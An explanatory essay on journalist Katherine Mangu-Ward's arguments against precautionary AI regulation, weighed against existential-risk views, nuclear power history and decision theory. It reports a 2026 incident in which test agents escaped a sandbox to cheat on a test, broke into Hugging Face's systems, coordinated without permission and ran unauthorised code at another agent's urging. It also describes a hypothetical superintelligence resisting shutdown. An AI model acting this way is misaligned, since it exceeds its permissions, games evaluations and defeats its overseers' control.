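# Katherine Mangu-Ward on AI Existential Risk and the Precautionary Principle

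## Mangu-Ward, existential risk and the precautionary principle

Katherine Mangu-Ward is an American journalist and the editor in chief of *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. She argues that governments should not restrict artificial intelligence over harms that have not happened. Most of her evidence comes from how governments treated earlier technologies, especially nuclear power and social media, and little comes from how AI works. Her opponents are AI safety advocates, the researchers and campaigners who hold that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that this calls for action now. The dispute involves two ideas, existential risk and the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules for acting under uncertainty.

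Mangu-Ward studied philosophy and political science at Yale and joined Reason magazine as an intern in 2000, according to its staff biography, *Katherine Mangu-Ward*. She worked at *The Weekly Standard*, a conservative magazine, and *The New York Times* before returning to Reason and working her way up, according to the Fraser Institute's *Katharine Mangu-Ward*. She sits on the board of Students for Liberty, a libertarian student organisation, and has given a TED talk on what capitalism gets right and governments get wrong. Her cover stories include a defence of plastic bags and an argument that readers should almost certainly not vote.

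Juliette Sellgren, who hosts a podcast for the free-market foundation Liberty Fund, interviewed Mangu-Ward on 24 April 2024. The transcript, Sellgren's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on AI* (2024), is the fullest account of her outlook. In it, she calls herself a techno-optimist, meaning someone who expects new technology to improve life on balance, and aligns herself with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". The manifesto appeals to her partly because it names three writers she already admired: Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian who credits modern wealth to a new respect for commerce and invention; Virginia Postrel, a former editor of *Reason* who defends open-ended change against planning; and Marian Tupy, who collects data on long-run human progress. She said that a manifesto that drew on McCloskey had her 80 percent persuaded before she started.

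Mangu-Ward, a libertarian, told Sellgren that she tries never to say the free market will take care of a problem, because the phrase suggests a deity who will step in. In her view, markets are made up of people, who still have to choose well. For AI, this means that individuals should try the tools, companies should release them responsibly, and the public should forgive companies that make mistakes. Her example of a forgivable mistake was Google's Gemini image generator, which produced images of a multi-ethnic army when asked for German soldiers of the Second World War.

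Mangu-Ward called herself "a dilettante and an amateur" on AI, but said she has some expertise in public policy and in the relation between the state and innovation. By her own account, her judgement deserves more weight on what regulators tend to do with a new technology than on whether a future machine could escape human control.

### Her writing on AI

The earliest of her main texts, the April 2015 cover story *The Robot Revolution Is Here* (Mangu-Ward, 2015), discussed the fear that machines would leave people without work. She compared it with a 1961 story in *Time*, "The Automation Jobless", whose author expressed the same fear in nearly the same words. President Lyndon Johnson later set up a national commission on the problem, but by the time it reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent. Mangu-Ward gave extinction one paragraph, noting that Elon Musk had called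 AI a "demon" and that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had gathered famous signatures for an open letter. She called the letter "vague" and moved on to laser eye surgery. She predicted that people would do as they always had, "anticipating and adapting where we can, muddling through where we can't", a line that reappeared in Reason's *Archives* (2024).

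*We Can't Imagine the Future of AI* (2024) is Mangu-Ward's introduction to Reason's June 2024 issue on AI. It is partly a tribute to Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician who had died that March. Vinge popularised the term "Singularity" for the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Mangu-Ward treats AI's unpredictability as its chief attraction, and quotes the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who says that an AI held to predictable behaviour "can't do very much". She presents the issue as a picture of the field "before regulators have had a chance to screw it up". She also quotes Greg Lukianoff, a free-speech advocate who warned Congress of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

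Mangu-Ward's arguments in these texts don't assume that AI will stay weak. In 2015 she described her readers as being in the elbow of an exponential curve, and in 2024 she used almost the same image. Vinge's Singularity is roughly the event that AI safety advocates fear. She accepts that something like it may be near, but disagrees with them about how to respond.

Other people wrote the remaining articles in the June 2024 issue. One summary line on Reason's contents page for the issue reads, "Bureaucrats in cubicles will kill more people than Terminator robots will." The line fits Mangu-Ward's outlook, and she told Sellgren that she reads and questions everything in the magazine, but publishing it as editor does not make it her own statement.

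The April 2024 interview ranges more widely than the introduction. Mangu-Ward talks about office work, the cloned voice that reads *Reason* articles aloud in her name, extinction, government surveillance, nuclear power, and the need for hopeful stories that can compete with tales of doom. She says people who have never fired a gun are more likely to fear guns and want them regulated, and she expects that using AI will calm people in the same way.

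Mangu-Ward's latest solo text on AI is "No One Can Control the Future", a column published by Reason on 2 July 2026 that opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to put half the shares of the largest AI companies in public hands. Her latest discussion of the subject was on 14 September 2026, in Reason's *Is AI really an existential threat?* (2026), an episode of the *Reason Roundtable* podcast. She and three colleagues spent the first twenty-odd minutes discussing technology leaders' call to slow the development of the most advanced systems. They asked whether to believe the companies' warnings, and whether regulation would reduce real dangers or shelter the dominant firms from competition. The published summary doesn't attribute a position to any of the four editors, so it isn't evidence of what she now thinks. She was still editor in chief on 1 December 2026, when she joined Reason's *LIVE*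 (2026), a fundraising broadcast in which the panel took questions on any topic.

### Existential risk from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The worry about AI starts from superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their aims line by line, and training can produce aims the developers did not intend. Alignment is the task of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. When alignment fails in a weak system, its owners notice and retrain it or switch it off. A superintelligence with the wrong aims might foresee the correction and prevent it, because it could not reach its goal once switched off, and less capable humans might be unable to stop it. The argument does not assume that the AI is conscious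 or malicious, although Mangu-Ward, talking to Sellgren, described the fear as one of robots that "gain sentience" first. It does assume that the failure cannot be repaired, which weakens the comparison with 1961, because muddling through works only if people survive their first mistake.

In the passage that Mangu-Ward quotes, Wolfram also says that an AI will sometimes do "things that aren't things we thought we wanted". She offers this as a reason for excitement, but an AI safety advocate could read it as a summary of the alignment problem.

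### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The precautionary principle grew out of environmental and health regulation. Its everyday version is "better safe than sorry", but people have turned that idea into many different rules, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural. The principle is partly a response to regulators repeatedly setting aside early warnings, such as those about asbestos and lung disease, because nobody had yet proved a causal link. Proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

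The standard weak form dates from June 1992, when governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a state may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as its reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental harm. States apply this approach "according to their capabilities". The principle rules out only this reason for delay, so a government may still decline to act because the threat is minor or the remedy too expensive.

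The strong form of the principle comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting and published the outcome in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this version, any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough to call for precautionary measures, even if the harm is not grave or the measures are not cheap. The participants also moved the burden of proof from the public to an activity's proponents, who, in the organisers' words, "must vouch for its harmlessness". The Rio text concerns the environment, but the Wingspread group wanted a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors", which would include software.

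Suppose a company wants to sell a new insulating fibre, and a few animal tests hint at lung damage. Under the practice that let asbestos through, the regulator has to prove the harm, and the company can sell the fibre freely in the meantime. Under the weak principle, the regulator must still point to a serious threat and choose a measure worth its cost, such as masks for the workers who install the fibre, but the company can't block that measure just because the link is unproved. Under the strong principle, the company has to show that the fibre is safe before selling any. If the tests never settle the question, the fibre stays on sale with masks under the weak principle but is kept off the market under the strong one.

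Critics often object that the strong form would halt all progress because nobody can prove a thing harmless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a misreading, since the proponent has to meet a set threshold of proof rather than reach absolute certainty. Much then depends on where regulators set that threshold. The encyclopedia also gives an argument for moving the burden of proof that rests on incentives rather than caution. If a company may sell a product until someone proves harm, it has a reason not to look for harm, but if it must demonstrate safety, it has a reason to run the tests. For AI, the strong form would require a developer to show, to some agreed standard, that a new model is safe before releasing it. The weak form would only stop the developer, or a legislator, from rejecting affordable safeguards on the ground that catastrophe remains unproved.

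Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that her "big framework" is to look hard at "the opportunity cost of our fear", opportunity cost being the value of what people give up when they choose one course over another. She thinks anyone who can tell a story about AI going badly should also tell one about it going well and compare the two, though she admits that people will probably misjudge which is more likely. Defenders of precaution start from the same admission, because they intend their principle for cases where the stakes are high and nobody can assign trustworthy probabilities. The Wingspread participants also distrusted weighing risks against benefits because, in their experience, risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave "the benefit of the doubt to new products and technologies".

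Decision theory makes the clash more exact. One formal reading of precaution is the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. A rival reading is minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given scenario is the gap between what it yields and the best that any option would have yielded there. The example payoffs below come from the encyclopedia, with the worst case and largest regret worked out for each option.

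| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious option | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Bold option | 15 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Maximin picks the cautious option because its worst payoff is 6, compared with 5 for the bold option, and so gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If Scenario 1 had a probability of 0.99, the expected payoffs would be 6.99 for caution and 14.90 for boldness, and maximin would look absurd. Minimax regret picks the bold option even without the probabilities, because it counts forgone benefits as losses. This is close to what Mangu-Ward asks for. But the result depends on the worst payoff. If the 5 were replaced with minus 1,000, a crude stand-in for extinction, the largest regret of the bold option would be 1,006, and both rules would favour caution.

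The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has proposed four conditions under which maximin is reasonable. Reliable probabilities must be unavailable, the decision-makers must care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes must be realistic. A techno-optimist will deny that the second condition is met, because she cares a great deal about the gains from a transforming technology. AI safety advocates will emphasize the third. The fourth depends on whether AI catastrophe is realistic, the technical question Mangu-Ward says she is least equipped to judge.

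Mangu-Ward argues against the precautionary principle without using the phrase in either the April 2024 interview or the June 2024 introduction. She told Sellgren that people are not very good at trying to "predict and forestall the specific negatives" of a technology, and that guardrails that sound innocent can do great harm, with nuclear power as her chief example. The phrase appears elsewhere in the magazine's coverage of AI bills, in an unsigned summary line listed with Reason's *OpenAI Is Open To AI-Generated Erotica…but Not 'Porn'* and warning of proposed legislation that "would enshrine tech-killing precautionary principle into law".

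Mangu-Ward never names the precautionary principle, so she never says which form of it she rejects. Her complaints about regulators who strangle a technology in advance count most against the strong form. It is less clear how much she disagrees with the weak form, since she also grants that even a very small chance of annihilation is worth taking seriously, and that it is right to keep asking whether something done now could reduce it.

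## The small chance of human extinction

Even a very unlikely catastrophe may deserve action now if it would kill everyone and the action would make it less likely. Mangu-Ward discussed this argument in her April 2024 interview with Sellgren and associated it with effective altruism. That movement began as a critique of philanthropy and urged donors to buy mosquito nets instead of supporting the opera. Some effective altruists later reasoned that neither cause matters if everyone is about to die, so they turned to climate change, nuclear weapons and AI. Mangu-Ward said that even if the chance of annihilation were extremely small, people would still have to take it seriously.

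Mangu-Ward called it a fair question whether anything done now might reduce the chance of extinction. But she said she had little faith in anyone's solution, and that many of the people who claim to have one are "full of beans". She also discussed the nuclear and climate threats, which are on the effective altruists' list of dangers. Her "bias", she said, is that people overstated both, and she thought much of what they did about them was "wasted effort or counterproductive". She added that plenty of people would disagree with her.

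Her estimate of those past efforts is hard to check, because there might have been no nuclear war even if treaties and safer command systems had been useless. Her answer also does not refute the reasoning behind the argument, since she accepts that a tiny chance of annihilation could justify action but doubts that anyone knows which action would help.

### The opportunity cost of fear

Mangu-Ward thinks the comparison she asks for, between hopeful and fearful stories about AI, is skewed toward fear from the start. She told Sellgren that people take the gains from a technology for granted once they have them. Her example was email, which office workers hate because they have forgotten how hard it used to be to gather a group for a discussion. She also believes that evolution has left people more receptive to stories of doom. In her own hopeful stories, which were modest, AI takes over the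 part of each job that the worker does worst, and a personal tutor replaces an hour with a mediocre teacher in front of 37 children. A rule that delays the tutor deprives children of better lessons, although nobody will see that loss.

A small calculation makes the weighing more exact. It is an illustration, not hers. A rule is worth having if

(chance of catastrophe) × (share of that chance removed) × (loss) > benefit forgone

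Take the loss to be 8 billion lives, roughly the number of people now alive.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share of the chance removed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | one tenth | 8,000,000 |
| 0.01% | one hundredth | 8,000 |
| 1% | minus one tenth (the rule backfires) | −8,000,000 |

Suppose the rule also delays medical advances that would have saved 600,000 people. A rule that saves 8 million expected lives is still well worth having, but one that saves 8,000 does far more harm than good. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the rule has to remove only 0.75% of that chance to save as many expected lives as the delay loses. If the chance is 0.01%, the rule has to remove 75% of it, and few regulations work that well. Both sides agree that extinction would be an immense loss, but they disagree about how likely it is and how much a given rule would help.

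A rule backfires if, for example, it stops careful developers while careless ones carry on. Some people who fear AI take this possibility seriously. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Counting the generations who would never be born makes extinction a far greater loss, but it doesn't justify a counterproductive rule, because it multiplies the damage from that rule by the same factor.

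Mangu-Ward mostly questions how much of the risk a rule would remove. She doesn't estimate the chance of catastrophe. Her doubts count against expensive measures with uncertain effects, but much less against research into which measures work, since doing that research means giving up little and could provide the answers she thinks are missing.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their warning on more than a small chance of extinction. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written by a disappointed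 reader, quotes this sentence.

Neil Chilson, who reviewed the book in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning before attacking it. They define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, and expect machines to overtake humans at both because machines are faster, have perfect memory, and can copy and redesign themselves. They then describe an extreme version of the alignment problem, in which a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from human values would pursue those goals relentlessly and eliminate people who interfered. It might use up the atmosphere's oxygen for some project of its own, or kill people to prevent them from building a rival.

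If the authors are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, avoiding it gives up almost nothing, because no one would be alive to benefit from its medicine or tutoring. The remaining loss is the value of the weaker systems that their proposed worldwide ban would also hold back.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite past cases, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl, in which people played down a catastrophic risk. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) counters with failed prophecies: Malthus on population, the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. Mangu-Ward reasons similarly. She told Sellgren that people always believe a new technology is unlike earlier ones, and that "this time it's not different". But the Guardian review also warns that "a serial doom-monger" can still be right. False alarms are a reason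 to trust a forecaster less, but they are weak evidence about whether a particular machine is safe. The historical record is also biased, because nobody would be left to record human extinction.

### A more moderate case

Someone can reject much of the book and still think that the companies should stop. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, agrees with about half of it. The reviewer compares humans trying to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning a cookie raid, who don't know enough to see which clues will give them away. But the reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend two of their assumptions: that nobody could soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer is also unsure whether developers can shape what an AI wants, and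 guesses that current projects will produce systems that are superhuman in only some respects.

The reviewer nevertheless concludes that no one should be building superintelligence. He or she argues that if Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, few people would be reassured by the thought that it was probably overselling the programme. This argument is harder for Mangu-Ward to answer than the book's, because it requires only a substantial chance of catastrophe and companies that are serious about their plans. Mangu-Ward thinks people are prone to fear new technology, but the reviewer thinks most people are calm about superintelligence only because they don't believe anyone can or will build it.

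### Chilson's reply

In his review, Chilson, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, disputes the chance of catastrophe itself, which Mangu-Ward did not do in the interview. He accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. He argues that understanding and acting are separate capacities. An economist, for example, can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a journey time but can't clear the traffic. He says the language models behind chatbots only predict. Companies build agents on top of them, but according to Chilson, the parts that set goals and carry out plans use traditional techniques that engineers can inspect.

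He also denies that people lose control of whatever they don't fully understand. Nobody designs or fully understands markets, which grow out of many individual decisions, yet they have produced prosperity. A superintelligence would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that respond to its actions, and some of these systems are too complex for any intelligence to predict efficiently.

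His point about complexity is a reason to doubt that an AI could plan the whole future of civilisation in advance, but causing human extinction would not take that much foresight. Humans have wiped out many species without being able to predict the ecosystems those species lived in.

Chilson favours "thoughtful governance" of cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption. His harshest criticism is of the book's proposals to halt research and destroy rogue data centres, which he calls "astoundingly casual authoritarianism".

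### Unpredictability as promise and as danger

The idea that some systems are hard to predict also appears in Mangu-Ward's own work, as a reason for hope. In an April 2024 interview, which she published as *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, Wolfram told her that one has to run certain systems to learn what they will do. He calls this computational irreducibility.

The Wolfram passage in Mangu-Ward's introduction to Reason's AI issue comes from the same conversation. She quotes it as a reason for excitement, but in the interview it is part of his answer to her question "How are we going to screw this up?" Wolfram first said that AIs will suggest courses of action, much as a GPS gives directions, and that many people will simply follow the suggestions. Then, in the lines she quotes, he described a trade-off between usefulness and control. Mangu-Ward replied that societies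 already restrict people with rules and probably suppress some innovation by doing so.

Wolfram warned against restricting AI so tightly that it does only what people want and only what they can predict. Developers could try to impose the first restriction without the second. A strong chess program plays moves that its programmers can't foresee, but they know that it will try to win. Most of the benefits Mangu-Ward hopes for require only that AI find unexpected methods, while AI safety advocates fear that it will pursue unexpected aims.

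Vinge supports Mangu-Ward more directly. She ends her introduction with his 2007 remark to *Reason* that the Singularity "may be the most likely of the noncatastrophes" of the century, but she gives no argument for this opinion. She also cites his 1993 lecture on the Singularity, subtitled "How To Survive in the Post-Human Era".

Wolfram gave her another argument that suits her politics better. When she asked whether competition among AIs might ease ethical concerns, he said a society of AIs would be more stable than "the one AI that rules them all". He thought such a society would prevent some kinds of disaster, though only "at a superficial level".

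### Developers who seem scared

Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that the fears of people who build AI had given her the most pause. Some of the biggest figures in the industry, she said, "seem scared of their own creation". She was inclined to listen to them, though she did not think their fear settled the matter. She did not care what Senator Chuck Schumer found frightening, because in her view he knew nothing about the subject.

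Sellgren then asked whether the developers might be hoping to write the rules for their competitors. Economists call this rent seeking, the pursuit of profit through favourable rules instead of better products. Mangu-Ward said people should always watch for it, and that the developers' defensiveness made her suspect it. She singled out Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was "absolutely scathing" when people accused him of it. But she did not think rent seeking fully explained the warnings. Companies usually seek protective rules once they are established, as she said Facebook did, and in 2024 no AI company had a secure lead to protect.

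Even proof of rent seeking would only make a warning weaker evidence of danger, because a self-serving warning can still be true. Sellgren also asked why frightened developers keep building AI. The reviewer in The Argument suggests that some consider superintelligence inevitable and would rather build it themselves, and that others believe they can make it friendly as they build it.

### The Hugging Face incident

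The evidence about developers' fears has changed a good deal since that interview. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). In August, OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The AI agents got onto the internet, shared their discoveries with one another, and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

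No human directed the agents to do this. They were trying to cheat on the test, and most of the activity concerned tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would score it. Some recognised that the activity was unethical and withdrew. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then ran it when another agent told it to.

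Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI consulted the security firm CrowdStrike, and two organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the models' behaviour. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused part of the training of its latest models. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

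The damage was limited and people repaired it, so Mangu-Ward could reasonably call this a case of muddling through. But the incident fits poorly with Chilson's claim that language models do not pursue goals and that engineers design the parts of an agent that do. These agents pursued a goal for days, across systems they had no permission to enter, and OpenAI believes that their habit of communicating without permission came from training.

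The incident is also relevant to Mangu-Ward's doubt that anyone knows what would help. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. These findings concern one kind of test and do not directly address extinction, but they show that some precautions can remove most of a related risk. OpenAI already had several such safeguards but had not applied them to this test. One of its teams had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security response in July did not know its extent.

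### The November 2026 statements on pacing

On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies called for limits on their own industry. Amodei had already argued in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

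Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urged AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, and to put safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

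Mangu-Ward's suspicion of rent seeking applies more to some of these measures than to others. Mandatory audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they could protect the leading companies from competition. A limit on the most advanced systems restrains the leaders first and gives their rivals time to catch up. A voluntary delay puts the company that makes it at a disadvantage, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's delay is therefore better evidence of real concern than a request for regulation, although a reputation for safety also has commercial value.

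Some AI safety advocates think these steps are too small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed Amodei's essay but doubted that a slowdown in the United States alone could make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argued that reducing the risk that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one.

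Mangu-Ward does not appear to have responded publicly to the Hugging Face incident or to the November statements. In her latest column on AI, *No One Can Control the Future* (*Reason*, August/September 2026), she argues against Senator Bernie Sanders.

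## Nuclear power as the warning against precaution

Mangu-Ward told Sellgren that nuclear power was, in many ways, the best analogy for how people should think about AI. In her account, people saw what nuclear weapons could do, and later saw a couple of reactor accidents that she called "genuinely horrible". They knew roughly what they stood to gain, since an earlier generation had talked of electricity "too cheap to meter". But they feared a few specific harms so much that they essentially strangled the industry with constraints. She considers this a huge mistake. She thinks people underestimated the value of cheap, clean energy by orders of magnitude. They probably also misjudged the danger, because safety technology would have kept improving, as it has even since the United States turned away from nuclear power.

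Mangu-Ward warned that putting up guardrails "sounds perfectly innocent and perfectly fine" but leads to places "much darker and more harmful than we can imagine". Tightening a reactor rule can keep a coal plant open, though nobody intends that, because people still need electricity and will get it from something else if the reactor never opens.

Andreessen makes the same complaint in the manifesto she admires. In a passage reposted by Nucleation Capital (2023), an investment firm, he calls nuclear fission a "silver bullet" for almost unlimited energy without emissions. He also says President Richard Nixon was right to call in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000.

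### Deaths per unit of electricity

Nuclear power's safety record supports Mangu-Ward. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, which is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
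| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear death rate is based on an estimated 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, divided by all the nuclear electricity generated from 1965 to 2021. Estimates for Chernobyl vary widely. A much higher toll would make nuclear power look more dangerous than wind or solar, but still less dangerous than fossil fuels. If Chernobyl killed a hundred times as many people, the nuclear rate would be about 0.5, a sixth of the rate for gas. The fossil fuel rates are probably too low, because they come from a 2007 study of European power plants, which have strict pollution controls. Our World in Data estimates that the true global rates could be four to nine times higher.

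These numbers make it easier to estimate how many people die when fear keeps a reactor from replacing coal. A large reactor generates roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so it would prevent about 200 deaths annually, even at the lower estimate for coal.

### Japan after Fukushima

Japan provides a more direct test, because all its nuclear power stations stopped operating after the Fukushima accident of 2011. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that fossil fuels replaced nuclear power and electricity prices rose. People then used less energy, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did.

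In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) put the Fukushima accident's toll at a projected 130 deaths from radiation and an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation. Extrapolating their results to the whole country, they concluded that deaths from higher electricity prices probably exceeded that toll within four years. The margin depends on the toll they chose, which is well below the 2,314 deaths that Our World in Data assumes. But they counted only deaths from higher prices, not any from the extra air pollution.

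On these figures, the evacuation killed about nine times as many people as radiation will, which shows that a protective measure can itself be deadly, as Mangu-Ward says of guardrails. This doesn't prove that the evacuation was a mistake, because radiation might have killed far more people if everyone had stayed.

But the Japanese shutdown is an imperfect guide to AI policy, because it took away a power supply that people already relied on. The closest equivalent would be to switch off the AI systems that hospitals and businesses use today, whereas many AI safety advocates mainly want to hold back more powerful systems that nobody has built yet. That would also mean forgoing any benefits those systems would bring, but it wouldn't cause a sudden shortage.

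### Why American reactors became expensive

The evidence is weaker for her claim that fearful rules strangled the industry. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied 50 years of American construction data in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They found that changes in safety regulations were only one of numerous factors behind the excess cost, according to MIT News. They also found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, although repetition normally lowers costs. They cited historical records that attributed 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, which include engineering work in the contractors' offices.

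Reactors cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt in South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, compared with more than $8,000 in the West, according to an MIT report described by the journalist Jeff McMahon. The researchers blamed project design and construction management much more than regulation.

A defender of Mangu-Ward could answer that regulatory and engineering costs are hard to separate. If a regulator changes a rule while a plant is half built, engineers have to redo their work, and the accounts will list the expense as engineering. Construction data also leave out reactors that were never started because voters or investors were frightened. But South Korea and China regulate nuclear power too, so regulation alone can't make reactors unaffordable. Even there, a one-gigawatt reactor costs $3 billion to $4 billion, which suggests that "too cheap to meter" exaggerates what Americans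 gave up.

For AI, this history is a better argument against unstable or badly designed rules than against guardrails in general.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more general version of Mangu-Ward's complaint, which Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, applies to AI. He calls the precautionary principle "incoherent" because its supporters presume that an activity should be regulated whenever it threatens harm, but don't examine the harm the regulation might do.

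His objection works best against the strong form of the principle, which requires a reactor to stay shut if the company can't show that it is safe. But shutting it exposes people to coal smoke and cold homes, so whoever orders the closure should have to show that closing it is safe, and can't do that either. Applied consistently, the principle rules out both running the reactor and closing it, and people seem to get clear guidance from it only if they look at just one of the two dangers.

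Sunstein suspects that loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than one enjoys gains, leads supporters of precaution to notice what a new technology might take away and overlook what a restriction would. Mangu-Ward similarly thinks people take the benefits of technology for granted. Sunstein also thinks many supporters of precaution wrongly assume that natural things are safer than new ones, and he offers tobacco as a counterexample.

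The objection gives Mangu-Ward a good reason to reject the strong principle but little reason to reject the weak one, which already requires measures to be worth their cost. It does not show which danger is greater. It also counts against a blanket presumption that guardrails are harmful. When she warns that guardrails lead somewhere worse than people can imagine, she is asking people to avoid an action because of harms that nobody can specify, which is how people who favour precaution reason about AI.

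Sunstein himself says that some of the hardest cases are activities that have large benefits but could cause a catastrophe whose probability nobody can specify. A post on Ethics Unwrapped considers AI such a case and concludes that the precautionary principle offers little help in deciding what to do, but that "better safe than sorry" is still decent advice when experts are talking about an apocalypse.

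### Reactor accidents and extinction

An AI safety advocate can accept everything Mangu-Ward says about reactors and still reject the comparison, because reactor accidents are limited in scale. People survived Chernobyl, studied what had gone wrong and changed how they built and ran reactors. Learning from accidents is a large part of why nuclear safety improved. If an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it, so Mangu-Ward can't assume AI safety would improve in the same way.

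A good safety record can be misleading. Hydropower caused about 176,000 deaths between 1965 and 2021, and 171,000 of them came from the failure of China's Banqiao Dam in 1975. Without Banqiao, hydropower's death rate would be 0.04 per terawatt-hour, the same as wind's. Someone who relied on the record in 1974 could have missed nearly all of the danger.

Ronald Bailey, *Reason*'s science correspondent, answers in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023) that developers should learn by trial and error, because getting everything right in advance would take superhuman foresight. He quotes Altman, who wrote that OpenAI would release less powerful systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. Trial and error works well for failures that show up early and stay much the same as systems improve, but less well for the one AI safety advocates fear most, a system that stops its owners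 from correcting it. Weak systems can't do this, so years of correcting them successfully would be poor evidence about a system that could.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how reversible they are. Extinction is permanent, while a country that wrongly abandons nuclear power can start building reactors again, though too late for the people who died from coal smoke in the meantime.

### Limits on nuclear weapons

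Governments also tried to control nuclear weapons, with a different result. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Most countries have since promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their nuclear material. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

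Mangu-Ward thinks much of the effort against nuclear dangers was wasted. She could point out that India, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs anyway, and that many other countries might have held back because of the expense or because an ally promised to defend them. No one can know what would have happened without the treaty, but the outcome was much better than Kennedy feared, and state control may well have helped.

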